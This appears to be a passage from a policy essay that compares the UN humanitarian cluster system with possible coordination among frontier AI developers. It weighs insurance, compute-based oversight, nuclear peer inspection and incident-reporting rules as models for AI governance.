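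The failures of aid agencies are a safer guide to AI than their successes. If organizations with shared principles and no shareholders still protect their income and territory, companies will probably do so too. The successes may have depended on goodwill that companies lack. But the profit motive can also favor coordination. A serious accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them, so each has a selfish reason to care about the others' safety.

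Aid agencies compete with one another, but UNICEF cannot use a better water program to threaten the World Food Programme. Governments expect advanced AI to affect military power, so competition among aid agencies does not answer the objection about national rivalry. The closest humanitarian case is discouraging, since the International Committee of the Red Cross left a cluster in Haiti because of the cluster's link to a peacekeeping mission. Lessons from the clusters apply best to companies whose governments trust one another, and to subjects on which rivals want the same thing, such as keeping biological weapons away from terrorists.

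### How well the evaluations identify causes

Neither evaluation could compare countries with and without clusters, but some of their explanations have better support than others.

| Finding | Main evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agencies do more when an informed Humanitarian Coordinator presses them | The DRC differed from five other countries | One success with several possible causes |
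| Clusters that choose which projects get money become divided | Events in the DRC, which then changed its rules | Nobody measured the effect of the change |
| Detailed databases expose duplication | Records from Haiti, Uganda and the occupied Palestinian territory | The records do not show whether people were better off |
| Agencies keep their own surveys to raise money | Interviews, and people's reports of repeated questions | Motives are hard to confirm |
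| The benefits of clusters slightly outweigh the costs | The evaluators' overall judgment | No common unit of measurement |

The DRC had several advantages at once, so we cannot tell from its better results which of them mattered or whether all were necessary. Steets and colleagues considered areas without clusters, but conditions there differed too much for a fair comparison. In long crises they could follow one place over time, but security, funding and weather changed along with coordination.

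Findings based on opinion also depend on who was asked. The evaluators interviewed more than 700 people in the six countries, including 328 UN staff and only 44 people who worked for local charities. In the survey, 46% of respondents said clusters made it easier to involve governments, but the evaluators found that clusters had often undermined local coordination.

Almost all the aid organizations agreed that coordination had improved. But people affected by the crises, for example in Myanmar and Uganda, had not noticed a marked change in the level or quality of aid when clusters were introduced. Both groups may be right, because better coordination does not necessarily lead to more or better aid. Academic research cannot settle the matter, because researchers have described clusters far more often than they have tested them. *Coordinating the Provision of Health Services in Humanitarian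 Crises* identified 24 case studies, and clusters appear in 16 of them.

An explanation is most credible when records or a contrast between countries support it and it fits what the organizations stood to gain. For example, people reported being asked the same questions repeatedly, which fits the agencies' financial interest in running separate surveys. The evaluations therefore identify some causes of failure fairly well, but give much weaker evidence about what would have prevented it.

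### Donors, irreversible harm and speed

A factor that leads aid agencies to coordinate may be weaker or absent in AI. Donor money gave organizations a reason to take part in clusters, and joint appeals encouraged clusters to write strategies and work plans. A forum of AI developers has no such funding to attract members.

However, donors used their power unevenly. Steets and colleagues found that some prioritized proposals developed in clusters, while others had no contact with them. Many gaps went unfilled and standards went unmonitored, even though donors could have demanded better. These failures are probably more likely in AI, where nobody has the same control over every organization's budget.

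The possibility of irreversible harm limits how much AI organizations can learn by trial and error. When the clusters in the DRC caused conflict by allocating money, the country changed the rules. Badly run aid can lead to deaths, but the aid system survives and can do better in the next emergency. A disaster caused by a powerful AI system might leave no such opportunity.

Mengesha notes that nuclear safety and public health built trust and common procedures over decades, often after disasters. He thinks that more severe harms and shorter response times make this way of learning undesirable or impossible for AI, so organizations must prepare before the first disaster. He is right about the worst harms, but developers can still learn from smaller incidents, such as the breach at Hugging Face, if they tell one another what happened.

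The speed of AI development creates another difficulty. Steets and colleagues visited the six countries between September and December 2009 and published their findings in April 2010. With a similar delay, an evaluation of an AI developer could describe safeguards for a model the company had already replaced. Someone therefore has to check compliance while the work is under way, as evaluators inside the companies have begun to do. The causes of coordination failure remain when development is faster, and rivals have less time to consult one another.

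### Who could play the donors' part

Investors are the closest equivalent to donors, since they can refuse to fund a careless developer. But they profit if the developer dominates the market, and if it causes a disaster, they lose at most what they invested.

Large customers have a better reason to demand safety, though mainly for themselves. A bank that buys a model wants to be sure that it will not leak account details, but has much less reason to ask whether the model helps other users make weapons. Governments also buy AI and should care about both risks, so their procurement rules could cover harm to outsiders. Those rules would apply only to companies that want government contracts.

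Cloud providers and chip makers control the computing power that every frontier developer needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments allow developers to assemble large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. Under the proposal, countries without certified rules for frontier AI could not import the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods under one set of nuclear export controls. Cloud providers could impose similar conditions, but some build their own models or own shares in developers, so governments would probably have to require them to.

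Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less appealing if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. The rules behind it single out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but by 2026 some leading models needed fewer. Regulators would have to lower that threshold or find a better one. Excluded countries might also see the scheme as the Soviet Union saw the American plan of 1946.

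Insurers would have their own reason to prevent a disaster, because they would have to pay for it. They can inspect a developer, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it. But insurance also makes carelessness cheaper for the developer (moral hazard). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard. In some industries, insurers have failed to reduce harm because they underpriced coverage to win customers or encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper.

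Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion that could cause $500 billion in damage would lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident or to buy insurance for the rest. Trout therefore recommends a law that requires coverage for catastrophes, ideally from a specialized insurer that the developers own together. The law would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns.

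Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, or 4% of the damage in this example. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices, and the AI policies they sell today cover small and medium accidents with products. Trout works for a company in this business, but the company did not fund the research. Insurance could help pay for inspections and reward careful developers, but governments would still have to deal with the largest risks.

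### Four other models

Other fields have also had to coordinate organizations or countries that guard their independence. Four of their arrangements add something that the clusters lacked.

| Model | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection of US nuclear plants | Inspections that affect insurance premiums | Needs a strong regulator behind it |
| The IAEA's incident scale | A common vocabulary for how serious an event is | Each country rates its own events |
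| The International Health Regulations | A deadline for warning others | No penalty for a late warning |
| Lead agencies for US infrastructure | A government body responsible for each sector | Often relies on voluntary action |

The nuclear operators probably have the best record. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they realized that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades their plants. According to Trout, INPO relies mostly on peer pressure and has been unusually effective. The industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and uses the inspections when it sets premiums. The federal regulator can also revoke a license. Trout says INPO once got a company's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

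INPO's inspections did not prevent serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had gone on for years, and the regulator had not stopped it either. Sharing safety methods was also easier for nuclear operators than it is for AI developers, because most operators were regional monopolies and lost no customers by doing so. Even so, they did not start policing one another until after an accident, although a law had made them share the cost of a major disaster since 1975.

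The IAEA's scale rates nuclear events from 1 to 7. Mengesha values this kind of shared vocabulary because organizations do not have to negotiate the meaning of terms during a crisis. But it does not guarantee a quick or accurate rating. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan first rated the event 4, then raised it to 5 a week later and to 7 only after a month. AI incidents would be harder to rate because they can fall into several categories at once, but a rough scale would place little burden on developers.

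Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency. In April 2009 the United States reported cases of a new flu strain, and WHO declared an emergency a week later. The system worked less well at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when WHO learned of the outbreak from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant, and within days other countries banned travel from the region. Fear of lawsuits could discourage AI developers from reporting honestly, just as fear of travel bans could discourage countries.

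Unlike a cluster's lead agency, the federal agencies that lead the 16 US infrastructure sectors sometimes have legal powers. The Transportation Security Administration relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines until May 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel supply to the East Coast. Within three weeks, the agency ordered important pipeline operators to report attacks within 12 hours. Naming a lead in advance had not prevented the attack, but it meant an agency with authority could respond quickly.

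These are individual cases, and none shows what would have happened without the arrangement. Still, they suggest that voluntary coordination works better when a public authority can step in. Neither the clusters nor the planned standards authority for AI can count on that.

### Which lessons carry over

The table rates the main humanitarian lessons against each group of objections. The ratings are judgments.

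| Lesson | Profit and national rivalry | Weak evidence | Donors, irreversible harm and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members withhold criticism from a leader that funds or competes with them | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Organizations keep information and tests that bring them money or influence | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Gaps stay open unless someone has both the duty and the means to fill them | Holds | Holds | Holds |
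| Organizations agree on formats more easily than on goals | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Peer review improves plans | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| An informed official can make lead organizations do their job | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Organizations can set up coordination after a disaster and correct it later | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Voluntary coordination is worth its cost | Fails | Fails | Fails |

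The lessons that survive every objection mostly describe how coordination fails. They apply to any organization that protects its income and avoids spending money or effort on things that mainly benefit others, and companies have at least as much reason as charities to do both. The lesson about formats is the exception, and the wide use of the IAEA's scale supports that lesson.

Peer review partly applies to AI. Rival developers can judge one another's safety work, but the chance of funding gave organizations in the clusters a reason to submit their plans. AI developers would need another reason, such as lower insurance premiums. The lesson about an informed official is based mostly on the DRC, but a national regulator could take on that role for companies in its own country.

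Aid agencies can set up clusters within a day of an earthquake because the need is obvious and more help can still save lives. It may be too late for AI developers to organize after a dangerous model is stolen, so they need to agree on contacts, reporting forms and emergency powers beforehand.

The judgment that clusters are worthwhile does not carry over to AI at all. That judgment was close even for aid, and the stakes in AI are different. An AI body that prevented one catastrophe could justify decades of meetings, while an ineffective one could do serious harm by persuading governments that they did not need to act.
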